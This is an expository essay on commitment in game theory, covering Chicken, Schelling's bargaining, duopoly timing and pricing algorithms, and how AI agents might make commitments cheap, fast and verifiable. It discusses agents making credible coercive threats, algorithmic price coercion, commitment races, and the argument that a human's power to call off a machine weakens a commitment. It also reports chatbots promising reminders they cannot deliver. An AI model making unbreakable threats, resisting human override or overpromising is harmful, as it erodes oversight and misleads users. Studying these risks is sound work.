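# What commitment-timing models predict when commitment is cheap, fast and verifiable

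## What commitment is, and the four quantities that AI agents might change

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A commitment is an act by which a player removes or penalises some of its own later choices, so that others must plan around the choices that remain. A general who burns the bridge behind the army commits to fighting. A builder who signs a contract with a penalty for late delivery makes a weaker commitment to finish on time. Economists have studied who commits first and who profits since the 1950s, and most of their models assume that commitment costs money, takes time or is hard to prove. AI agents, which are programs that buy, negotiate or run other software on someone's behalf, may weaken each of these assumptions.

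### Equilibrium in a game of Chicken

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff (a number for how good the outcome is) for every player at every combination of strategies. A player's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for treating equilibria as predictions. If everybody believed a forecast that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better by acting against it, and the forecast would fail. When a game has several equilibria, this argument doesn't establish which one to predict.

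Chicken has three. Two drivers race towards each other on a road too narrow for both, and each can yield or stand firm. Each prefers to stand firm if the other yields, but if both stand firm they crash, the worst outcome for both. In the table, the row driver's payoff comes first, and L (zero or more) is the loss in a crash.

| | Other driver yields | Other driver stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
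| **Stand firm** | 4, 1 | −L, −L |

A driver's best response is to stand firm if the other yields (4 beats 3) and to yield if the other stands firm (1 beats −L). So there are two equilibria in which one driver stands firm and the other yields. Because the payoffs are symmetric, they don't determine which driver gets the 4. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, because either driver would then do better by standing firm.

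In the third equilibrium, both drivers randomise. Let p be the probability that the other driver stands firm. Standing firm earns −L if the other driver also stands firm and 4 if the other yields, which averages 4 − (4 + L)p. Yielding earns 1 or 3 in the same two cases, which averages 3 − 2p. A driver randomises only if these averages are equal, since otherwise the driver would always choose the better option. Setting them equal gives p = 1/(2 + L). Both drivers face the same payoffs, so both stand firm with that probability. They crash with probability p², and each earns 3 − 2p on average.

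When L rises from 0 to 8, each driver stands firm 10% of the time instead of 50%, crashes fall from 25% of plays to 1%, and the average payoff rises from 2 to 2.8. A worse crash leaves the drivers better off because they yield more often.

The loser's payoff also affects the risk of conflict. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background paper for that year's economics prize, describes two countries that can each send troops into a disputed territory, and shows that improving the outcome for the country that backs down can make war less likely. In the driving example above, with L = 0, raising the yielding driver's payoff from 1 to 2 cuts each driver's chance of standing firm from a half to a third, and the crash rate from 25% to about 11%.

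People often avoid the randomising equilibrium by following custom. In Myerson's example, two people can each claim or leave an asset worth 99, and each loses 1 if both claim it. In the randomising equilibrium, each claims it 99% of the time and gains nothing on average. If both believe that the asset belongs to one of them, that person claims it, the other leaves it alone, and nothing is wasted. Commitment can produce the same result when they share no such belief.

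### Why fewer options can help

If one driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of the other, that driver can only go straight. The other driver now gets 1 by yielding and −L by going straight, and so yields. The driver who committed is the leader, and the one who saw the commitment and responded is the follower. By giving up an option, the leader has raised its payoff from an average of 2.8 (at L = 8) to a certain 4.

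Together, though, the two players now get 5, less than the 5.6 they averaged without the stunt. At L = 0 they do better with the stunt, getting 5 instead of 4, and the two totals are equal at L = 2. So in Chicken a successful commitment always shifts payoff to the leader, but it raises the total only when crashes would otherwise have been frequent.

The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) argued that in a negotiation "weakness is often strength", and that the power to constrain an opponent may rest on the power to bind oneself. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he recalled that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory (not the book itself), and then saw it confirmed over five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

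The best-known illustration in the 1956 essay is a house sale. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000. Telling the seller so achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. Any price above $16,000 now costs the buyer more than the house is worth. At $17,000, for example, the total is $22,000. A forfeit of $4,000 would have been just enough. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling requires that the bet be irrevocable and that the seller be able to see it. If both conditions hold, the buyer has given the seller what accident lawyers call the last clear chance, the final opportunity to prevent an accident.

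Union leaders do something similar when they stir up their members before a wage negotiation so that the leaders could not accept less than $2 an hour even if they wanted to. But these devices are clumsy, because the leaders and the employer may not know how firmly the leaders are committed. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit, and he imagined a culture where everybody accepts the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. In that culture, the first person to name a firm price wins, and bargaining theory is reduced to strategy and the mechanics of communication. Software agents could create something like it, and how closely they would match it depends on four separate quantities.

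### The four quantities

The cost of making a commitment is what a player gives up to bind itself. Saying "cross my heart" costs nothing. A firm can commit to a large output by building an expensive factory with low running costs, which may raise its average costs but still be profitable because competitors hold back. A program might be able to commit just by adding a rule to its code. Putting an agreement into a form that a machine can enforce has so far been slow, skilled work, but language models are now doing much of it.

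The cost of breaking is what a player loses by going back on a commitment already made, and it is infinite if the commitment is irrevocable. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes soft devices, which attach a penalty to some choices, from hard ones, which remove those choices. The house buyer's bet is a soft device, and it is weaker than it looks because the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. The seller could threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party would collect nothing. The seller could not do this with a device that executes by itself, because there would be nobody to approach.

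Reaction lag is the time between one player's commitment and the moment the other can see it and respond. Schelling illustrates this by having the "cross my heart" bargainers write letters. A commitment binds when its author signs it, but the other bargainer learns of it only when the letter arrives, and may have signed a clashing one in the meantime. These commitments are incompatible, because if both players honour them the result is the conflict outcome, which here means no sale. The lag can even favour a player who cannot be reached, provided the other knows this, since no message can deter someone who doesn't receive it. Software can greatly shorten the lag, but it also shortens the time needed to commit, so two programs that bind themselves within the same millisecond can still make incompatible commitments, as two people can when their letters cross.

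The last quantity is verifiability. A commitment is verifiable if the other side can check it without trusting the speaker. Verifiability is narrower than credibility. Schelling remarks that a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. His threat is credible even though nobody has verified it. A commitment made by software may be verifiable, because one program can read another's code.

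### Cheap to make, cheap to break

"Cheap commitment" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which of these quantities is low. Suppose a driver in Chicken announces "I will stand firm" and owes a penalty k for yielding. If the other driver stands firm regardless, the announcer gets −L from standing firm and 1 − k from yielding, and so will yield unless k is greater than 1 + L. That threshold is 1 when L = 0 and 9 when L = 8, so a worse crash requires a larger penalty. With k = 0, the announcement changes no payoffs, and the equilibria are the same as before. The background paper for the 2005 prize gives the general rule that commitments that are cheap to reverse do not win large concessions.

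Language models behave much as the rule predicts. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games with three to five players. The researchers assigned each player a public announcement. Each model saw all the announcements, including its own, and then chose its action privately, with no penalty for departing from its announcement. On average, the models did so in 56.6% of scenarios. Because the models didn't make the announcements themselves, this result is better evidence of how weakly an announcement binds without a penalty than of how honest the models are.

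A promise can also fail because nothing was ever set up to carry it out. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots for things such as a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow. A chatbot without a scheduler does not run again until the user writes, so it cannot keep a promise to send a reminder. Four small open-weight models, with no tools and no information about their own set-up, promised or claimed something impossible in 45.9% of their responses. The rate for a frontier model was 4.4%, mostly because it declined or asked a question instead. Even when a scheduler was available, every model sometimes made the promise without calling it, which left nothing in place to send the reminder.

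The case that should interest a strategist is a commitment that is cheap to make and expensive to break. People seldom get that combination, but the argument is that AI agents might because they are programs.

### AI systems as commitment devices

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an AI system might promise to erase private information and actually do so, which no human can do at will. It might also carry out an agreement whose conditions are too complicated for an ordinary contract. Another agent could, in theory, read its code before deciding how to deal with it.

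There is some evidence that automatic execution helps. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical models crossed a board of coloured squares. Each player held chips of mainly one colour and often needed its partner to pay for squares of the other. Under plain promises, 32% of the agreed payments did not arrive. The rate ranged from 1% for one model to 94% for another, and some of the players who defaulted may have run out of chips. When the players could instead sign a contract that a program carried out move by move, their joint score rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum.

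The form of the contract mattered as much as its existence. The researchers also tried a contract written in ordinary language, which a separate model interpreted at each move. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 46% of games with this contract, 61% with no contract, and 79% with the programmed contract. The players seem to have relied on the vague agreement and stopped making the extra trades they still needed. The six models were well behind the best models of late 2026, and stronger ones may handle loose wording better.

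A more ambitious design aims for commitments that an agent cannot break. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) observe that a legal penalty falls on the people or companies behind an agent and gives the agent no reason to comply. They propose that the parties write the terms in a formal language. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to those terms. A small program called the Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. In their travel example, an agent working for a travel agency tries to book a partner hotel that pays commission but has no rating yet. The terms require a rating of at least 7 out of 10, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. Both sides can check beforehand which software the Airlock is running, so they need not trust its host.

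The same contract caps the family's travel spending at €2,000. Schelling's essay describes a buyer's agent who can pay no more than $16,000 and whose board of directors cannot meet for months. A software agent buying under a spending cap that the seller can inspect is in the same position, so the cap that protects its owner from waste would also put pressure on the seller to lower the price. The parallel is imperfect, because the Airlock restricts the agent but not the owner. An owner who can start a second agent with a higher cap can raise the limit at any time, while Schelling's board must wait until it can meet.

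Hammond and colleagues warn that credible commitment is "dual-use", because whatever lets an agent make a believable promise also lets it make a believable threat. Criminals who use ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data for money, earn more if they can guarantee that payment will bring the data back. Coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more common if threats came with precise conditions and nobody could doubt them. Hammond and colleagues also raise the possibility of a commitment race, in which each side gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has done.

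Readable code is the part of the case with the weakest support in practice. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes games in which each player submits a program that reads the opponent's program. The best language models scored above 85% on questions about such code, but the programs were short. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) reports more cooperation as programs learn more about each other, but notes that a gap remains between its toy programs and large neural networks. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that an agent's owner may reveal only part of the code, or change it after the inspection. Inspection can verify a commitment only if the inspected code is the code that later runs, which is why the Airlock's design emphasizes proving what is running.

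Rigidity is a danger even when every device works as built. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer order one. That guarantee made sense as a deterrent, but it also left little chance to stop a launch once something had triggered it. Hammond and colleagues recommend that a person be able to call off the machine in high-stakes uses, though they note that some commitments may be credible only so far as no human can intervene. Schelling had made the same point about threats in general. Any loophole that the other side can see weakens the commitment, and a person's power to call off the machine is a large loophole.

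## Choosing when to move: two firms that can each lead or wait

A driver can win a game of Chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window first, but this doesn't show which driver will do it. Economists have studied that problem mostly in duopolies, which are markets with two sellers. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg described a firm that fixes its output before its competitor does. According to *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996), he thought that theory could not, in general, establish which of two firms would lead. Later work made the timing itself a choice. The standard models come from *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games* (Hamilton and Slutsky, 1988), published as a journal article in 1990.

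### What leading is worth

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the market price is 1 minus their total output. If the other firm produces q, a firm that produces x earns x(1 − q − x), which is largest at x = (1 − q)/2. When both choose at the same time, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3 and each earns 1/9.

If one firm commits to its output first and produces x, the follower's best response is to produce (1 − x)/2. The leader then earns x(1 − x)/2, which is highest when x = 1/2. The follower produces 1/4 and the price falls to 1/4, so the leader earns 1/8 and the follower 1/16. Compared with moving simultaneously, the leader gains 1/8 − 1/9 = 1/72, an increase of one eighth, while the follower loses three and a half times that amount. If both firms produce the leader's quantity, the price is zero and both earn nothing.

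When firms compete on price, the preference reverses, and each would rather follow than lead. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) gives an example with two similar but not identical products, where each firm sells 1 minus its own price plus the other firm's price. If the firms choose simultaneously, both charge 1 and earn a profit of 1. If one firm goes first, it charges 1.5, because it knows that a high price will lead the follower to raise its price too. The follower charges 1.25 and takes some of the leader's customers. The leader earns 1.125 and the follower about 1.56, so both earn more than they would by choosing simultaneously, but the follower gains more.

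### Announcing a date

Hamilton and Slutsky's announcement game has two periods. Each firm announces which period it will act in, and the announcement is binding. Both firms see the announcements and then act in the announced order. A firm can commit to acting early without yet deciding what it will do.

When the firms choose quantities, announcing "early" is each firm's best choice whatever the other does. If the other is early, a firm gets 1/9 by also being early and 1/16 by following. If the other is late, it gets 1/8 by leading and 1/9 by waiting. So both announce "early", neither leads, and each earns the same 1/9 as if neither could choose a date. *Stackelberg versus Cournot equilibrium* (1999) finds that simultaneous play also predominates under much more general demand and cost conditions, though sequential play is natural under some restrictive conditions.

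When the firms set prices, the difficulty is that each hopes the other will move first, so there is no race. A firm prefers to move late if the other moves early (a payoff of 1.56 against 1) and early if the other moves late (1.125 against 1). In two of the three equilibria, one firm moves early and the other late, and in the third both randomise.

In *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (Fonseca, Müller and Normann, 2005), experimental subjects played the announcement game with quantities. The theory predicts that both firms will choose the first period, but a substantial proportion of subjects chose the second.

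### Leading only by fixing the action

In the other game, which economists call the action commitment game, a firm can lead only by fixing its output in period one. It can't reserve the early slot beforehand. A firm that waits sees what the other firm did in period one and then chooses its own output. This is closer to commitment as Schelling described it, because a firm that leads must commit before it knows whether the other firm is committing too.

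There are three equilibria in which neither firm randomises. In two of them, one firm commits to 1/2 and the other waits and produces 1/4. In the third, both commit at once to 1/3. Both waiting is not an equilibrium, because a firm that expects the other to wait can earn 1/8 instead of 1/9 by leading. Price competition has the same three equilibria, except that firms commit to the leader's price or the simultaneous-move price instead of a quantity.

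The equilibrium in which both commit at once is fragile. A firm that expects the other to commit to 1/3 can wait, see the 1/3 and respond with 1/3, which earns the same 1/9. If the other firm produces a different quantity, the firm that waited can adjust. So waiting is never worse than committing to 1/3 and is sometimes better.

Any cost of committing early, however small, eliminates the equilibrium in which both firms commit to 1/3. If each pays c to commit, each earns 1/9 − c, and either would gain c by waiting. One firm leading while the other waits is still an equilibrium if c is below 1/72, because the leader's 1/8 − c is then more than the 1/9 it would get by waiting. Above 1/72, both firms wait and then choose simultaneously.

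It would be natural to conclude that cheap commitment produces a clear leader. Matsumura, Murooka and Ogawa (2009), in *Randomized Strategy Equilibrium and Simultaneous-Move Outcome in the Action Commitment Game*, show why that conclusion is too quick. When c lies between zero and 1/72, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms randomise between committing and waiting. If each commits with probability p, the quantity it commits to is (1 + p)/(2 + 4p), and p solves

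(1 − p)²(2 + p) / (144(1 + 2p)²) = c.

At a cost of about 0.0011, or 1% of the simultaneous profit, each firm commits to 0.375 half the time. At a cost of 0.0001, each commits to roughly 0.345 about 81% of the time. As the cost goes to zero, both firms almost always commit, and to almost exactly 1/3, so this equilibrium, in which both firms use the same strategy, converges to the simultaneous outcome.

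Making commitment cheaper thus leaves three possible outcomes: one firm leads, the other leads, or both commit and end up where they would have been without the option. Laboratory evidence favours the last. Matsumura and colleagues cite quantity-competition experiments in which leader–follower outcomes were rare and simultaneous outcomes common. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) explain such results differently, arguing that people reason only a few steps ahead about each other. With a realistic average number of steps, their model rules out the leader–follower equilibria but allows for early movers who commit to a quantity between the simultaneous quantity and a leader's.

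### Lead or wait, and nothing in between

Firms in the action commitment game can hedge by committing to a modest quantity. Suppose instead that each firm can only commit to a quantity of 1/2 or wait.

| | Other firm leads | Other firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Lead** | 0, 0 | 1/8, 1/16 |
| **Wait** | 1/16, 1/8 | 1/9, 1/9 |

This is a game of Chicken in which leading corresponds to standing firm. In the randomising equilibrium, each firm leads with probability p. A firm earns (1 − p)/8 on average by leading and p/16 + (1 − p)/9 by waiting. These are equal when p = 2/11, so both firms wait in 67% of plays, one leads in 30%, and both lead and earn nothing in a little over 3%. Each firm's average profit is 9/88, or about 0.102, which is 8% less than the 0.111 it would earn if neither could commit.

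If committing costs c, each firm commits with probability p = (2 − 144c)/11, which is zero at c = 1/72 and rises as the cost falls. Each firm's average profit is 1/9 − 7p/144, so both earn less as commitment gets cheaper, and least when it is free. If firms can instead choose what quantity to commit to, average profit in the randomising equilibrium falls from 0.111 to about 0.104 as the cost drops from 1/72, then climbs back to 0.111 as the cost approaches zero. Profit recovers because a firm can commit to a smaller quantity to reduce its loss if both commit. At c = 0.0001, two firms that both commit still earn about 0.107 each.

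A firm may also be able to commit only to a range of actions. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies a leader who can rule out some of its own actions while the follower can't commit at all. If the available commitments divide the leader's possible actions into separate, unbroken ranges, its profit falls between the simultaneous level and the full leader's level. Where it falls depends on the direction of the restriction. In the duopoly above, a leader that has seen the follower settle on 1/4 would like to cut its own output from 1/2 to 3/8. A floor of 1/2 prevents that and is worth as much as committing to the exact quantity. A ceiling of 1/2 is worth nothing, because both firms still produce 1/3. Some menus of commitments with gaps or overlaps can leave the leader worse off than if it had no power to commit.

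### Who leads?

When the firms are identical, the action commitment game gives no reason to expect one rather than the other to lead. To predict which firm leads, Van Damme and Hurkens study firms with different costs. They use risk dominance, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's criterion for choosing between two equilibria when the players are unsure which one to expect. Roughly, it selects the equilibrium that is less risky to play.

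In the two-option game, suppose firm A still produces at no cost but firm B pays 0.1 per unit. A's leader quantity is then 0.55 and B's is 0.4. If B waits, A gains 0.0168 by leading. If B leads, A loses 0.0625 by leading as well instead of following. A therefore does better by leading if it thinks the chance that B leads is below 21%. For B the gain is 0.0089 and the loss 0.0506, so it does better by leading only if it thinks the chance that A leads is below 15%. Because A is willing to lead at a higher chance that its rival also leads, risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which A leads. Van Damme and Hurkens prove that the low-cost firm also leads in the full game, where firms can commit to any quantity. That proof is much harder because it has to follow the firms' beliefs as they adjust step by step towards an equilibrium.

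Stackelberg had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In his numerical example, two firms both insist on leading and both lose money. The old-fashioned firm loses 593.75 and the modern, low-cost firm loses 487.50, and he expected the firm with the smaller loss to outlast its competitor. Van Damme and Hurkens observe that this argument depends on fixed costs. If the modern firm had a sufficiently expensive factory, the old-fashioned firm would win. Risk dominance ignores fixed costs, because a firm pays them whether it leads or follows.

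Van Damme and Hurkens acknowledge most of the result's limits. The proof covers only linear demand and constant unit costs. It does not establish who leads when costs are equal, because the same procedure then ends in a mixed-strategy equilibrium. Two firms that run the same software on the same hardware could have equal costs.

Which firm leads also depends on the number of chances to commit. With one commitment period before the final period, the low-cost firm leads. With two, the low-cost firm can safely wait through the first, since it will lead in the second if nobody has moved. Its competitor knows this and commits immediately, taking the lead. With three, the low-cost firm leads again. Van Damme and Hurkens take this alternation as a sign that a model with a few discrete periods is the wrong tool, which is a serious problem when modeling agents that could commit at any millisecond.

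In van Damme and Hurkens's follow-up on price competition, *Endogenous Price Leadership* (2001), the low-cost firm again leads, although both firms would prefer to follow. The high-cost firm gains more by following and so holds out longer. The two-option shortcut picks the wrong leader here, so it is not a safe substitute for solving the whole game.

### Fast software as a commitment to a rule

Hamilton and Slutsky don't explain how a firm that moves early commits to not moving again. Brown and MacKay point this out and offer an answer from online retail, where sellers use software that changes prices on a schedule. A seller whose system updates prices once a week commits to each price for a week, whether or not it meant to, while a seller whose system checks competitors every hour can respond many times during that week.

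Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at five large American online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019, about 3.6 million observations. Two of the retailers could change a price within the hour. One updated daily, in the early morning, and two updated weekly, just after midnight on Sunday. To see whether the fast sellers were reacting to the slow ones, they compared weeks in which a weekly seller changed the price of a product with weeks in which it could have done so but didn't. In the 72 hours after a weekly seller changed a price, the two fastest sellers changed their own prices 13% and 34% more often than usual.

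The fast sellers also charged less. For identical products, the daily seller charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly sellers charged 28% and 33% more. Differences in customers could explain part of this gap. Brown and MacKay found that differences in shipping and distribution costs were not the main cause.

Their model shows why speed might matter. In the example where simultaneous choice gives both firms a price of 1, suppose one seller sets its price for a week and the other can react during that week. Let s be the share of the week's sales made after the fast seller reacts. The slow seller then charges 3/(3 − s) and the fast one (6 − s)/(6 − 2s). If the reaction comes when half the sales have been made, the prices are 1.2 and 1.1, and the profits are 1.08 for the slow seller and 1.21 for the fast one. If the reaction is instant, the prices are 1.5 and 1.25, the same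 as when one firm leads and the other follows.

The slow seller has little reason to cut its price, because the fast one will respond before the cut has won many customers. A human manager could make the same threat, but if both sellers changed prices on the same day, the slow seller would have a whole week to profit from a cut. The software makes the threat credible by responding in time. This never requires acting against its owner's interest, because its rule is the owner's best response to whatever price it finds. In the terms used for Chicken, the slow seller is the leader and the fast seller is the follower, and the follower does better.

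The outcome depends on a seller's reaction lag relative to the other side's schedule. If both sellers become ten times faster, s is still zero and both prices return to 1. Sellers therefore have a reason to differ in speed. One seller would pay up to 21% of its profit to become fast when both are slow, and up to 8% to become slow when both are fast, even though slowing down helps its competitor more than itself. The choice of speed has the same structure as the announcement game with prices.

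To estimate the effect on the real market, Brown and MacKay fitted a five-seller version to the observed prices and to market shares that they inferred mainly from Google searches. In the fitted model, average prices were 5.2% higher than if all five had set prices simultaneously, profits were 9.6% higher (22% for the fastest seller), and consumers' gains from trade were 4.1% lower. These figures depend on the model, including its assumption that all five sellers have the same costs, but the differences in speed and price were observed directly.

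Better evidence that slowness works as a commitment comes from Australian petrol stations. An antitrust settlement meant to help drivers cut off one of the five main retailers from rapid, detailed data on its competitors' prices, while the others kept their access (University of Liverpool, *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals*, 2026). Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that price competition then softened and profits rose. Drivers paid more as a result. The researchers' explanation is that the retailer could no longer see its competitors' prices quickly enough to react quickly, so the others could treat its prices as fixed. Schelling's bargainer who can't receive a message is in a similar position.

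### Fast and bound at the same time

In all of these cases the fast seller follows its best response. It could do better if it could commit to a rule that it would later be tempted to abandon. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, separate the ability to react quickly from the ability to commit. One firm uses an algorithm, and its rival knows the algorithm's rule and maximises its own current-period profit. The table gives the algorithmic firm's price, then the rival's, then the algorithmic firm's profit.

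| | Can rewrite its rule every period | Stays bound to its rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Reacts no faster than the rival** | 1.00, 1.00; earns 0.75 | 1.14, 1.05; earns 0.76 |
| **Reacts at once** | 1.05, 1.14; earns 0.82 | 1.93, 2.15; earns 1.21 |

Either ability alone adds little, but together they raise the algorithmic firm's profit by 61%. Under the rule behind the last cell, the algorithmic firm charges 1.93 if the rival charges 2.15, and otherwise charges its best response to the rival's price. If the rival departs from 2.15, it can earn at most about 0.76, by charging 1.14, and it earns the same by complying. It complies, and its price is then above the 2.00 that both firms would charge under perfect collusion, which would earn them 1.00 each.

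The commitment must be binding because the algorithmic firm has a reason to break its own rule. If the rival charges 2.15, the algorithmic firm's best response is a price of about 1.38, which would earn it 1.44 for as long as the rival kept its price unchanged. If the algorithmic firm could rewrite its rule at will, it would switch to that price, and the rival would then stop charging 2.15. The binding commitment prevents this, while the algorithm's speed deters the rival from deviating.

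This is the clearest case among these models of one side winning, and it requires that only one firm be both fast and bound by its rule. The rival doesn't have to be sophisticated. Brown and MacKay find that prices move quickly to the same outcome in simulations where the rival knows nothing of the rule and learns from its own results.

Two sellers that both use pricing rules can do much worse than either intended. Brown and MacKay's earlier paper describes a book on Amazon that two sellers priced with software. One seller's software charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other's charged 1.270589 times the first's. Each rule was sensible against a competitor with a fixed price, but together they raised the price by about 27% with every round of updates, until it reached nearly $24 million.

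## Chicken when binding oneself is free and chances come fast

Two drivers who can both throw out their steering wheels can hurt each other without meaning to, as can two sellers with binding price rules. Suppose the drivers have a round before the cars meet in which each either commits to standing firm, at cost c, or waits. They choose simultaneously, then see each other's choice. If exactly one has committed, the other yields. If neither has, they play Chicken as before. Every attempt to commit succeeds and is immediately and completely binding, and a crash does the same damage however it happens.

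The solution below is calculated directly from the payoff table and is not a published result, but its limiting case agrees with formulas that economists derived for firms racing to adopt a technology.

### One round

Let r be the probability that the other driver commits, and v the average payoff from ordinary Chicken when both drivers randomise, which is 2 at L = 0 and 2.8 at L = 8. A driver who commits gets −L with probability r and 4 otherwise, less the cost, which averages 4 − (4 + L)r − c. A driver who waits gets 1 with probability r and v otherwise, which averages v − (v − 1)r. Setting the two equal gives

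r = (4 − v − c)/(5 + L − v).

With L = 0 this is (2 − c)/3, and each driver earns (4 + c)/3. Both drivers are worse off when commitment is cheaper, as were the two firms that could only lead or wait.

| Cost of committing (L = 0) | Each commits with probability | Average payoff | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 1.4 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 25% |
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 47% |

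At a high commitment cost of 1.4, one driver fairly often commits while the other waits, and the crash rate falls from 25% to 20%. But the drivers lose more to the cost of committing than they gain from fewer crashes. Once the cost drops below 0.8, they commit so often that crashes become more common than they were without the option. At a cost of zero, both commit and crash in four plays out of nine. In one play out of nine neither commits, and they crash in a quarter of those plays. The overall crash rate is therefore 17/36, or 47%.

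Both drivers would be better off without the option to commit, but they cannot just agree to ignore it, because a driver who expected the other to ignore it could commit and get a payoff of 4. Van Damme and Hurkens (1993), in *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing*, prove a general version of this for games in which players may commit early or wait. An equilibrium in which players randomise remains an equilibrium when they can commit early only if no player would gain by moving first. In Chicken both players would gain, so the randomised equilibrium does not last.

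The effect is smaller when a crash is worse. At L = 8 and zero cost, each driver commits only 12% of the time, the average payoff falls from 2.80 to 2.59, and crashes rise from 1% to 2.2%.

There are also two equilibria without crashes. In each, one driver commits and the other, expecting this, waits and then yields, so the payoffs are 4 − c and 1. The committed driver has no reason to wait instead if c is below 2 (or below 1.2 at L = 8), and if the other driver committed too, they would crash. When c = 0, the pair earns 5 in total, compared with 2.67 when both randomise at L = 0. As in ordinary Chicken, the drivers can't tell from the payoffs which of the two equilibria to expect.

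### More rounds before the deadline

A fast agent can do more than commit cheaply. It can look, decide, look again and decide again many times before the cars meet. Suppose, then, that there are several rounds, with simultaneous choice in each, and that commitment is free. If neither driver commits in a round, they face the same choice with one fewer round left, so the game can be solved backwards from the deadline. If v is the payoff with a certain number of rounds remaining, the payoff with one more is

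(4 + Lv)/(5 + L − v).

Ordinary Chicken fits the same pattern if we treat the meeting of the cars as one last round in which waiting means yielding. If v starts at 3, the payoff when both yield, the formula gives 2 at L = 0 and 2.8 at L = 8.

At L = 0 the formula reduces to 4/(5 − v). The payoff falls from 2 to 4/3, then 12/11, then 44/43, approaching 1, the payoff a driver gets by yielding to a committed opponent.

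| Rounds of commitment | Payoff, L = 0 | Crashes, L = 0 | Payoff, L = 8 | Crashes, L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 25% | 2.80 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 47% | 2.59 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1.09 | 56% | 2.37 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 1.02 | 59% | 2.16 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 60% | 1.23 | 12% |
| Very many | 1 | 60% | 1 | 14% |

The last row is given by 3/(5 + 2L), the chance of a crash when many rounds remain. In that case v is close to 1, and each driver commits in the current round with probability 3/(4 + L). If neither commits, they face another round like it, so the chance of a crash is the chance that both commit in a round divided by the chance that at least one does.

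With many rounds, a worse crash still makes the drivers more careful, and the chance of a crash falls from 60% to 14%. Unlike in ordinary Chicken, though, this doesn't raise their expected payoff, which is 1 either way. Gaining the ability to commit therefore lowers each driver's expected payoff by more when the crash is worse (1.8, against 1 when it is milder).

At L = 0, charging the drivers any fee below 2 for commitment still leaves them with a payoff of 1 once there are enough rounds. A fee of 1, for example, cuts the long-run crash rate from 60% to 33%, but the fees cancel out the gain from fewer crashes.

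### Where the leader's advantage goes

Drivers who can each try to lead average only 1, the same as a follower, although a successful leader gets 4. With many rounds left, the other driver is almost certain to commit in one of them, so waiting is worth about 1. Since the drivers randomise, committing must be worth the same as waiting, so the risk of a crash must cancel the leader's advantage of 3. At L = 0, a driver who commits meets another commitment in the same round 75% of the time, which gives an expected payoff of 0.25 × 4 = 1. At L = 8, this happens 25% of the time, and the expected payoff is again 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1.

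Economists know this as rent equalisation, from Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). In their model, two firms decide when to adopt a technology whose price falls over time, and the first to adopt earns more. Thijssen's *Equilibria in Continuous Time Preemption Games with Spectrally-Negative Markovian Payoffs* (2012) describes the contest at a given moment as a game of "grab the dollar". If one player grabs, it leads; if both grab, both suffer; if neither does, they play again. When the payoffs are 4 for leading, 1 for following and −L for both grabbing, Thijssen's formula for the chance that both grab at once gives exactly 3/(5 + 2L).

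Such results might depend on an artificial way of dividing time. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, checks this for the technology model by letting firms act only at fixed dates and then moving the dates closer together. For every such set of dates, there is one equilibrium in which both firms use the same strategy, and its outcome converges to Fudenberg and Tirole's as the gaps shrink. Wherever leading is more profitable than following, the payoff falls to the follower's.

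Yet in Steg's limit, two firms that start early enough never adopt at the same time. Unlike in Chicken, adopting very early is so expensive that a firm would rather follow. One firm adopts on the first date when the price has fallen enough to make leading worth as much as following, and each firm is equally likely to be the one. Near that date the advantage of leading is tiny, so each firm adopts with only a tiny probability in any short period. If that probability is one in a thousand, exactly one firm adopts in about two periods per thousand, and both adopt in one per million.

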